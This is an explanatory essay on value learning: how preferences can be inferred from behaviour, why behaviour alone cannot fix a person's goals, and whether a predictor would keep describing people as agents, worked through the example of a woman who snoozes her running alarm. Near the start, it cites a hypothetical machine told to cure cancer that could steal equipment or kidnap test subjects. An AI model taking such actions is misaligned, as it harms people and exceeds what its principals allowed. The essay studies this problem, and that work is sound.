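# Building a model of humans as agents into value learning, or waiting for one to emerge

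## What does it mean to give a value learner a model of the human?

Value learning is the attempt to get a machine to work out what people want from what they do, what they say, or both, and then act on it. Researchers turned to learning because people are bad at writing down what they want in a form that a machine can follow. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a machine far more capable than any person, with orders to find a cure for cancer that does the patient no harm. Those orders do not rule out stealing equipment or kidnapping test subjects, and a longer list of prohibitions would still omit whatever its writers had failed to foresee. Soares adds that a machine could understand what its operators meant without acting on it, just as people understand the role of sex in natural selection and still use contraceptives. A value learner has to form a description of what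 people want and use it in its own planning.

Most technical work on the problem takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error at collecting reward. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person values them. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a person or machine does in each situation. In chess the reward function can be as short as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while the policy has to supply a move for every position. Given a reward function, the program looks for the policy with the highest expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

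r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The function is easy to write down for chess. But Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, that often nobody knows what function to write down, even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

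Inverse reinforcement learning runs the calculation backwards and infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A good deal hangs on the word "optimal". Nobody can see a reward function in a record of what someone did. To get from the record to the wants behind it, the programmer has to assume how a person with given wants would act, and that assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does or says is the *human model*. Its place is easiest to see in the probabilistic version of the method, which Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans set out in an essay on its pitfalls:

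P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Given a record of a person's actions, the probability of a reward function R is proportional to how probable R was beforehand, multiplied, for each recorded action, by the probability that someone with R would have taken that action in that situation. The human model supplies the action probabilities.

The largest published use of the method that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, estimated how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the method works for getting from one point to another because people in such narrow settings act more or less rationally, and a simple model of their errors is roughly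 accurate. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Ana's alarm

The difficulty arises even in tasks much simpler than designing a city. Every evening Ana sets an alarm for six, labelled "run", so that she can run before work. Every morning she presses snooze until seven, when there is no time left to run. An assistant program on her phone has a log of sixty such evenings and mornings, and is meant to help her.

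Perhaps she prefers sleep. In that case, she is choosing well when she snoozes. Setting the alarm each evening also fits this preference, because it takes two seconds and lets her run if she wakes up fresh, though she hasn't woken up fresh in sixty mornings. The assistant should then let her sleep or suggest moving the alarm to seven.

Ana might instead want to run but be weak-willed. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people like this using *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k sets how steep the discount is. Suppose that the extra sleep is worth 5 to Ana at six and the run is worth 8 at seven, with delays in hours and k = 1. At ten the evening before, the sleep is eight hours away and counts for 5/9, or about 0.56, while the run is nine hours away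 and counts for 8/10, or 0.8, so she sets the alarm. At six, the sleep counts for the full 5 and the run for only 8/2 = 4, so she presses snooze, although her tastes have not changed. Someone who foresees such a reversal can take precautions, like the character in the paper who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café because the short one passes a doughnut shop. Help for Ana would be a similar precaution, such as having a friend ring the doorbell at five past six.

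Ana may instead snooze out of habit, pressing the button when the tone plays without weighing sleep against running. Steinhardt and Evans raise the same doubt about a pilot who hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. It is unclear whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values, and a programmer who feeds it to the learner as an "action" has already assumed that it is. If Ana's snoozing is a habit, a new alarm tone might be enough to get her up. If she is weak-willed, a new tone changes nothing, since she is awake and choosing to snooze. But the habit explanation doesn't include what Ana wants, so it gives the assistant no reason to stop the snoozing, even if it shows how to.

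Sixty more mornings of the same kind would not show which of these readings is right, and there is a general proof that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences. The preferences a program infers depend largely on its model of the human. Steinhardt and Evans show this with a calculation about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of writing and leaves it until the last day. A program that modelled her as acting optimally apart from random noise put nearly all its probability, after six idle days, on her not caring about the task. A program that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never reached that conclusion from the same record.

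People readily use their own models of humans to explain behaviour. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the path of a figure who either sets off towards the vegetarian café and ends up in the doughnut shop, or takes the detour, and asked them to rate several explanations. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the figure was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. They had already seen two episodes suggesting that the figure liked the café, so the result does not show that people would interpret Ana's log this way with no other evidence.

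The assistant could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour. To take "I want to run" at face value, the assistant needs a human model in which what people say about their lives is right, even if they act differently. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring a whole utility function from human behaviour, one participant points out that a proposal to rely on what people say about how they want their lives to go makes this assumption. He thinks the assumption is better than most but warns that it could still be false.

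### Two ways of describing the same person

The habit reading explains Ana's mornings without mentioning a goal, and philosophy of mind has terms for the difference between this and an explanation that does. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished several stances an observer can take to predict what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, the observer uses the system's material state and the laws of nature. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. A third, the *design stance*, relies on what a thing is for. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, illustrates it with an alarm clock, since anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it has springs or chips inside.

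A person can take more than one stance toward the same object. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to ask what move a rational player would make, while someone repairing it looks at the wiring. Dennett held in 1971 that the choice of stance is pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself, and that a person can switch back and forth without inconsistency.

An *agent-level description* describes a system in terms of beliefs, goals and choices. A *mechanistic description* describes it in terms of causes and effects, or inputs and outputs, without mentioning goals. A mechanistic description can be coarse or detailed, so "tone in, thumb out" is as mechanistic as a simulation of Ana's neurons.

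Dennett argues that agent-level descriptions reveal something even to observers who can do the physics. In his example, developed from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, Martian super-physicists watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords from the particles alone. Dennett argues that they still miss something if they do not see that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. That pattern is objectively there, and only the intentional stance brings it out. The example also raises a problem for value learning, because the Martians' perfect predictions have no variable for what the broker wants. A Martian who wished to do him a favour could not tell from them what he would like.

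Dennett's realism about beliefs and desires has limits. He concedes that the intentional stance gives no stable answer when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and he thinks no hidden fact settles exactly what they believe and desire. Ana may be such a case, because at ten in the evening she prefers to run the next morning, but at six she prefers to sleep in.

### Fixing the human model, or waiting for one

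A designer can fix the human model in advance, as in inverse reinforcement learning, by assuming that people act optimally, optimally with noise, or with a particular bias. Alternatively, the designer can train a system to predict as accurately as possible from all the available data about people, and hope that it learns to represent humans as agents because doing so improves its predictions.

That hope has some basis, because treating people as agents can make them much easier to predict. In Dennett's example, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen next. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone asking someone to bring wine when he comes home with the boss, and at once predicts that a car, two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by computing every junction on the route. A language model has a further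 advantage, because it learns to predict text that people wrote, and that text is full of talk about what people want. But such training scores only accuracy, and a capable enough learner may predict more accurately with a mechanistic description.

Accuracy can also be the wrong target even when the learner describes people as agents. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict the smoking well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. Rawat and Rust contrast inverse reinforcement learning with imitation learning, which copies a policy from pairs of situations and actions without needing to assume that the actions serve any preference. A perfect imitator of Ana would press snooze for her. Christiano concludes that the principle "more accurate models are better" leads only as far as mimicry. To do better by people than they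 do for themselves, a machine needs an account of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and he calls that account "the main affair".

Economists face a similar choice. They can use a reduced-form model, which summarises behaviour without any account of preferences, or a structural model, which assumes that people are pursuing something and estimates what it is. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little variation in the tax to learn from. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore used a structural model to estimate what Danish car owners prefer. They then computed what owners would do, and how well off they would be, under tax rates that had no close precedent. In the model, cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off. A summary of past purchases could not have produced these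 welfare estimates, but the structural model required the assumption that car owners are rational.

### The artificial intentional stance

In 2019 Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, used the term *artificial intentional stance* for the problem of getting a machine to describe people as people describe one another. A value learner needs this stance to get from raw sensory data to the idea that there are humans who want things. Steiner doubts that training for predictive power would produce it, because the stance is meant to differ from the machine's best-predicting model of the world, which he calls its "native ontology". He also thinks training for efficiency would not single it out, because people's own psychological models have changed over history, so more than one version must be workable. He concludes that the machine will need information from humans about how humans understand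 each other.

A value learner that models a human as an agent with desires also has to describe what the human wants in the human's own concepts. Steiner gives the example of a person who wants to eat a strawberry. "Strawberry" and "eat" belong to the person's picture of the world, in which a strawberry is something to get hold of and put in one's mouth, rather than a collection of cell walls and sugar molecules. Suppose the machine models everything as accurately as it can, with an added rule that the human is an agent with desires. If it then describes the fruit only in terms of biochemistry, its model contains nothing that the person's desire could refer to.

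Steiner makes the same argument about a trip to the gym in *The AI is the model*, summing it up as "abstraction is contagious". Once the machine describes the person in terms of wants, it has to describe the person's surroundings at a matching level. He compares this with the *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a given animal models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and of warm-blooded mammals, which the tick detects by a certain smell and temperature.

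Ana's plans likewise depend on many of her other concepts. At ten in the evening she wants a run, but nothing in a physical simulation of limbs and pavement is labelled "a run". Half an hour on a treadmill might count, and a walk on an icy morning might not. To tell, the assistant needs concepts of running, mornings and being late for work that roughly match Ana's. Steiner takes this as a reason to stop looking for a small, detachable object called "human values", since a utility function defined over every possible history of the world would be too large to build or use.

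Three designs are meant to give a machine an agent-level description of humans. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalized the *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. The synthesis of preferences starts with *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons a person makes between imagined situations within their own mental model, and combines them into a reward function. The search for a human-agent concept looks inside a *world model*, the learned part of a system that predicts what will happen, for a representation of people as agents. Soares similarly suggested marking off one part of a machine's model as the model of its operator.

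## Why can't a person's goals be read off from behaviour alone?

If Ana snoozes her alarm on sixty mornings, she may prefer sleep, or she may want to run but give in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more behavioural data is not enough to determine which. The proof assumes a machine that already has the person's whole policy and a model of how the world responds. Such a machine could predict every action Ana will ever take, so observing her further would add no information, but it would still have to work out what she wants.

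Two unknowns lie behind the policy. One is Ana's reward function R. The other is her *planner* p, the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if the planner, when it receives that reward function, produces that policy:

p(R) = π

Ana might prefer sleep and have a planner that always picks the best option, or she might prefer running and have a planner that discounts the future hyperbolically. Her policy is compatible with either explanation.

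Any other reward function can be made to fit Ana's behaviour equally well. For example, a reward function could give her 1 point whenever she throws her phone into a canal and 0 points otherwise. It can be paired with a planner that returns her actual policy whatever reward function it receives. The pair then predicts everything she does correctly, including the alarm at ten and the snooze at six, but it implies that she wants to throw her phone into a canal and is very bad at acting on that goal. The same construction works for every policy and every reward function, which completes the proof.

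Economists and computer scientists already knew of milder forms of the problem. Rawat and Rust count it among the basic difficulties of both fields that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even if the person is rational. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the order of Ana's preferences as it was. Some of it goes away when the observer watches a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe comes from not knowing how rational the person is, and watching more tasks need not remove it. In probabilistic terms, the chance of seeing a policy if the person has reward function R is

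P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

and nobody can calculate it without first saying how probable each planner is. They compare this to David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is.

### Three bad explanations that fit perfectly

The canal story is silly, but three other pairs cause more trouble because a short recipe produces each of them from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For Ana at six in the morning they look like this:

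| Pair | Reward for snoozing | Reward for getting up | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Returns Ana's policy whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, opposite reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

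All three account for Ana setting her alarm in the evening and pressing snooze in the morning. They differ in what an assistant should do to give her what she supposedly wants. With the zero reward, it has no reason to prefer any action. With the greedy planner's reward, it should keep her setting alarms and snoozing through them forever. With the anti-greedy planner's reward, everything Ana does is a mistake, so the assistant should stop her from setting the alarm in the evening and make her get out of bed in the morning.

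*Regret* is the usual measure of how badly an assistant could do if it didn't know which reward function was right. It is the gap between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the assistant's policy earns. Suppose the assistant decides on each of sixty mornings whether to wake Ana, and earns 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. If it wakes her on all sixty mornings, its regret could reach the maximum of 120, because she may want to sleep. If it wakes her every other morning, its regret is 60 whether she wants to get up or sleep, and no schedule can guarantee less.

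Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that the same holds in general, in work on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Here π is the machine's policy. The reason is the same as with the alarm. The machine's regret under the reward function that permits the largest regret, plus its regret under the negative of that function, is at least that largest regret. One of the two must therefore be at least half of it.

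This bound covers the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones such as canal-throwing. An assistant that could rule out the absurd ones might do much better. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient* in 2018, thought the bound added little to the earlier theorem. The reviewer recommended giving more weight to the paper's other result, which concerns the usual way of ruling out absurd hypotheses.

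### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. Any pair that fits Ana gives her policy in one short step, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair, in turn, takes only a few more symbols than the policy. The indifferent planner needs the instruction "return this policy whatever the reward", and the greedy pair needs "1 for what this policy does, 0 for anything else, then take the maximum". If K stands for complexity and c for the most that such conversions can cost, then

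K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), including the shortest one. The three degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations of Ana that exist.

A second result is that the explanation people would accept has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour, and the complexities of the two differ by at most c. Suppose the accepted explanation gives Ana's run a reward of 8 and her extra sleep a reward of 5, with a planner that uses hyperbolic discounting. The mirror image gives them rewards of −8 and −5, and its planner flips the sign of every reward before doing the same calculation. An assistant that adopted the mirror image would try to keep Ana from both running and getting extra sleep.

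Both results have proofs, but the proofs depend on c. Someone could invent a programming language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of Ana and every other pair takes a million symbols. The sensible account would then be the simplest, but the language's inventor would have had to know the answer already. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which c is intuitively low. The size of c matters because, under the standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. The NeurIPS reviewer complained that the corresponding constant in the submitted version could be large, and asked for an upper bound. But a gap of a few bits between Ana's account and its mirror image would reflect how a language writes a minus sign,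 which is a poor reason to believe that she likes running.

Banning the three degenerate pairs by name does not help much either, because similar pairs would remain. People have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, which would exclude all three. They reply that the pairs can be mixed, with an indifferent planner in some situations (say, Ana's mornings) and a greedy one in others (her evenings). Penalising slow programs does not make simplicity a workable criterion either, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy.

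The proofs do not show whether the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify how far each of a person's choices falls short of the best one, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between people and over time. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who heard an argument about a well-known puzzle of choice sometimes reversed their view of which answer was rational. A sensible pair would thus contain information about who is judging, as well as the information in the policy. *Preferences and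 biases, the information argument* summarises this as the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human values can be complex and still be part of the shortest program for human behaviour, if that behaviour comes from something like a planner working on a reward function. The degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy, would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer than it. The proved results allow this. However, the sensible pair has to yield a detailed record of Ana's mistakes, while the degenerate pairs yield a trivial one in which she errs either never or always. Unless some short calculation extracts the detailed record from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer. Philosophers and economists have long looked for such a calculation without finding one, which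 Armstrong and Mindermann treat as evidence for the conjecture, not proof. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the problem of the mirror image remains.

Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions, so the choice between them matters to a machine that acts on people's preferences. Physicists also have rival theories that no observation can separate, but there the choice makes no practical difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite. In the discussion under the essay, one participant imagines an AI that takes a man's coffee drinking for a mistake and helps him to cut down. By similar reasoning, the AI might decide that people who have never tried heroin are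 making a mistake, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

Choosing between the pairs requires more than fit and simplicity. It requires a premise about what counts as a person's goal or mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Observation alone cannot supply this premise.

### Speech, brains and experiments

Their theorem takes only the policy as evidence, but Ana's complete policy already includes what she says, because speech is behaviour too. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) also gives the machine psychology papers, Wikipedia, fiction and the behaviour of every other human, and the result still applies. One of the simplest explanations of all this material is that people are always rational and that their words are moves in a game, like a dishonest politician's speech. When Ana says she wants to run, she may be saying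 it because people like to hear it.

Armstrong also imagines an alien who concludes that humans are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, and that their calm private remarks are a social convention. When people take her aside and quietly explain her mistake, she takes this as more examples of the convention, so she can go on refining her theory for years.

In practice, what people say they want is also an imperfect guide. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared giving an AI agent a person's stated preferences with giving it a record of their past choices, when the agent had to choose between risky options for them. People who showed biases more often were harder to predict from either, especially from their stated preferences. In the discussion under Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes using both kinds of evidence and treating differences between what people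 do and what they approve of as signs of bias. For Ana, this would suggest that she wants to run, but it would also assume that her approval is less biased than her snoozing. Martin expects that a machine would still need some examples of what counts as a bias.

Brain data is a harder case because the theorem does not cover it. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy, meaning what it does in response to every input. *White-box* knowledge adds the agent's internal workings, such as its parts and how signals pass between them. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes what the parts mean, with one labelled "beliefs", another "preferences" and a third "action selector".

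Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what looking inside an agent can add to observing its behaviour. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, although he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, has concluded from his confidence that he will probably win, and hopes to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one could tell them apart by looking inside. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

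That settles the matter only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain come unlabelled. Scientists with a complete wiring diagram of Ana's brain would still have to decide which part to label "preferences". They could give the label to a single connection that passes signals along and count the rest of her brain as the action selector, which brings back the indifferent planner. Or they could label almost everything "preferences" and leave a tiny selector to carry them out, which is the greedy planner. Armstrong thinks that simplicity is a good guide for inferring internal structure from behaviour, but not for labelling that structure, because the degenerate labellings are often the simplest. Extra requirements, such as that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, help because they state part of what a preference is, which the wiring diagram does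 not show. This argument extends the theorem and has no proof of its own, but it is hard to see what feature of a neuron would show that it holds a goal.

An observer could also experiment on people instead of just watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates, and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. To this user, the rates seem to be 90 and 70 per cent. The user's choices will then follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user facing true rates of 90 and 70 per cent, so the observer can't tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

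Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can detect *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. But the proof assumes that the observer already has a model of how both users learn and of the form the bias takes. The observer learns nothing from the same test about a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure. And an experiment on Ana would show only what she does in one more situation, and the machine in the original theorem already knows that.

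### How much has to be assumed?

An observer can learn more about what a person wants by making a stronger assumption about that person. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer watching someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which kind is best for the viewer, but not how much the viewer values each of the others. If it instead assumes that the viewer's choices settle into a particular pattern of noise around the true values, it can recover those values too, provided their total is fixed.

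Designers can try to learn a person's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using twelve kinds of simulated agent in small grid worlds. They trained a neural network to turn rewards into moves as an agent did, then ran it in reverse to infer the agent's goals. When the network was first trained on tasks with known rewards, the inferred goals earned 89.5 per cent of the possible reward on average, against 67.0 per cent when the researchers assumed that the agents were optimal. The network also introduced errors of its own. For an optimal agent it reached about 87 per cent, while an exact model of the agent reached 98.1. The method also assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that the researchers know its rewards in some of them or that it is close to optimal.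 Without known rewards or a near-optimal starting point for the network, the average fell to 2.6 per cent in one version and below zero in another. Yet the version that scored 2.6 per cent predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal agent's moves correctly in new grids, against 63.6 per cent for the same method with the starting point.

Work on language models also makes assumptions of this kind. Developers often train these models on people's judgements of the models' answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to correct for biases in those judgements, and assumes that people have true preferences which their biases may obscure.

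People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being foolish. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A machine may need only a few such assumptions to get started. On the optimistic view in Armstrong's essay, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would teach the machine enough to read the psychology literature as information about people and not just as more of their behaviour. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine with a good grasp of human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

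On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is formally very close to paying more because it tastes better, though people call the first a bias and the second a preference. A machine that learned from a few examples would then make large errors in unlabelled cases, and making it more intelligent would not correct them.

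The theorem shows that, either way, the designers of the assistant on Ana's phone must make at least one normative assumption, but it doesn't help them choose which. If they assume that people mostly do what is best for them, the assistant will let her sleep. If they assume that what she plans calmly in the evening is what she wants, it will get her up.

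## Would a better predictor stop describing people as agents?

A machine can use a normative assumption such as "what Ana plans calmly in the evening is what she wants" only if its model of Ana includes wants. Designers who wait for a predictor to discover people's goals need it to start describing people as agents and to keep doing so as it improves. The risk is *mechanistic re-description*, in which the predictor replaces its description of people as agents with a mechanistic one that predicts better.

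Steiner thinks that training for prediction pushes a learner away from describing people as agents. He argues that human values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, less detailed than those of biology but more detailed than those of population statistics. A biological description of Ana's snoozing covers hormones, body temperature and muscle contractions, and a statistical one treats it as a point on a curve of when people get up. Neither mentions the run she would like to go for. If a learner is scored only on accuracy, nothing in its training keeps it within this range. With enough data and computing power, it can predict better by using lower-level descriptions, because they contain details that higher-level ones leave out. For example, a record of Ana's sleep cycles might help predict whether she will press the button at 6.00 or 6.02, which can't be predicted from the fact that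 she prefers sleep.

Adding text to the training data may not help. Steiner considers training a machine on both sensory data and human writing, so that its designers could call up a human concept by typing the word for it. He expects that the machine, given enough resources, would still come to model the world at a lower level and divide it up differently from people. In unfamiliar situations, the concepts it attached to words would then stop matching what people mean by them. He allows that there may be a way to make this work in practice.

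One commenter saw no reason why values should occupy such a narrow zone. The commenter wanted a healthy body, which is a matter of biology, and a large population of people living happy lives, which is a matter of population statistics. In the commenter's view, a machine that found a good way to express those values in lower-level terms would be doing what it should. The commenter also thought that Steiner's argument proved too much, because each brain encodes concepts in its own way, yet travellers who make an honest effort learn the values of people in a foreign country reasonably well.

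Steiner replied that the level of description matters when the machine has to extend a value to new situations. Someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs in a certain state want nearly the same things with today's medicine, but with much better technology the first might happily become a cyborg and the second would refuse. He accepted that people with different brains can likewise agree about every ordinary case and still disagree widely about thought experiments and visions of utopia. A traveller who understands foreigners well enough to predict their views on new questions has probably learned their concepts, which is more than a machine could get from a snippet of their behaviour.

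The commenter answered that extending what one has learned to new cases is a central problem in all of machine learning, so anyone able to build a very capable AI will have solved it. Steiner thinks that description covers several problems. A program may learn to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary perfectly and still fail at 33. Value learning is harder still, because the program must learn from flawed human examples and do better than the people who gave them. He argues that no training data determine how to do that, so the information has to come from the people who design the model and its training.

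Steiner's reply makes a good case that a purely biological account of Ana could mislead a machine in a world unlike ours. But it does not show that a learner would discard the agent-level account once it had the biological one. A doctor who studies biochemistry does not forget what health is. Whether a learner keeps both accounts depends on whether the agent-level one still helps it predict.

### Agent or device?

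One can calculate how much an agent-level account helps. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into a statistical test that compares two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that takes the system's inputs so far and returns a probability for each possible output. An *agent* description is a goal, from which one works out what a system pursuing it would do. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal, while the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

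The test gives each kind of description a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged over the possible goals, assign to the recorded behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move from what lies directly ahead and what the last move was. Their agents head for one of the balloons and sometimes make mistakes. The table gives the negative log likelihood (−ln A or −ln D) of several paths. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 means one kind of description makes the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other does.

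| What the triangle does | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal; 30.3 if goals may switch |

For the path where the triangle changes direction, the answer depends heavily on which agents are in the comparison. If every agent has one fixed goal, the path is about a trillion times as probable under the devices as under the agents. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the same path became about 700 trillion times as probable under the agents as under the devices.

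Ana resembles that triangle. At ten in the evening her goal is to run, and at six in the morning it is to sleep. A machine that has only models of single-minded agents might classify her as a device because none of its agent models fits her. Designers could reduce that risk by supplying better models, but every addition also makes it easier to find some goal that fits any behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as pursuing the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The paper argues that whether a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on what the observer has already decided to count as meaningful. The argument is philosophical, with no formal proof, but the two results for the same path are what one would expect if it is right.

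The comparison changes again if the learner has unlimited computing power. Suppose that the devices include every possible computer program, with the usual halving of probability for each extra bit. Some of these programs contain an *interpreter*, which takes a goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. Any agent can then pass for a device, at the cost of the c bits that the interpreter takes up:

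D ≥ 2^(−c) × A

The odds in favour of "agent" can never rise above 2^c to one, however long the machine watches. If c is 20, that limit is about a million to one. The agent descriptions can imitate devices in the same way if they include goals such as "do whatever this device would do", which is the greedy explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Each kind of description can then copy the other using a fixed number of extra bits, so the machine can't decide conclusively between them, however much evidence it has.

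Orseau and colleagues discuss a prior that also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so a device with an interpreter inside it is penalised heavily, while the agent descriptions in their scheme are not penalised for planning time. Almost everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by penalising long goals twice as heavily. The result therefore depends on which descriptions are penalised for planning time. A real predictor has to do whatever computation its description requires, including any planning. To predict Ana as an agent, it must work out what she will do from her wants and beliefs, which a simple rule about alarm tones makes unnecessary.

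### Ten mornings of snoozing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana has snoozed on ten mornings in a row and her assistant considers three explanations. If she prefers sleep, she snoozes with probability 0.7 on any morning. If she would rather run, the probability is 0.3. If a habit mechanism makes her snooze, the probability is 0.9, whatever she wants.

| Explanation | Probability of snoozing once | Probability of snoozing ten times running |
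|---|---|---|
| Agent who prefers sleep | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| Agent who would rather run | 0.3 | 0.000006 |
| Habit mechanism | 0.9 | 0.349 |

If its designers allow only the two agents and it starts with even odds, the assistant ends up with a probability of 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.000006), or 0.9998, that Ana prefers sleep. Yet the habit mechanism fits the ten mornings about 12 times better than the agent that prefers sleep. If Ana snoozes out of habit and would love to go running, the assistant is confidently wrong and will let her sleep.

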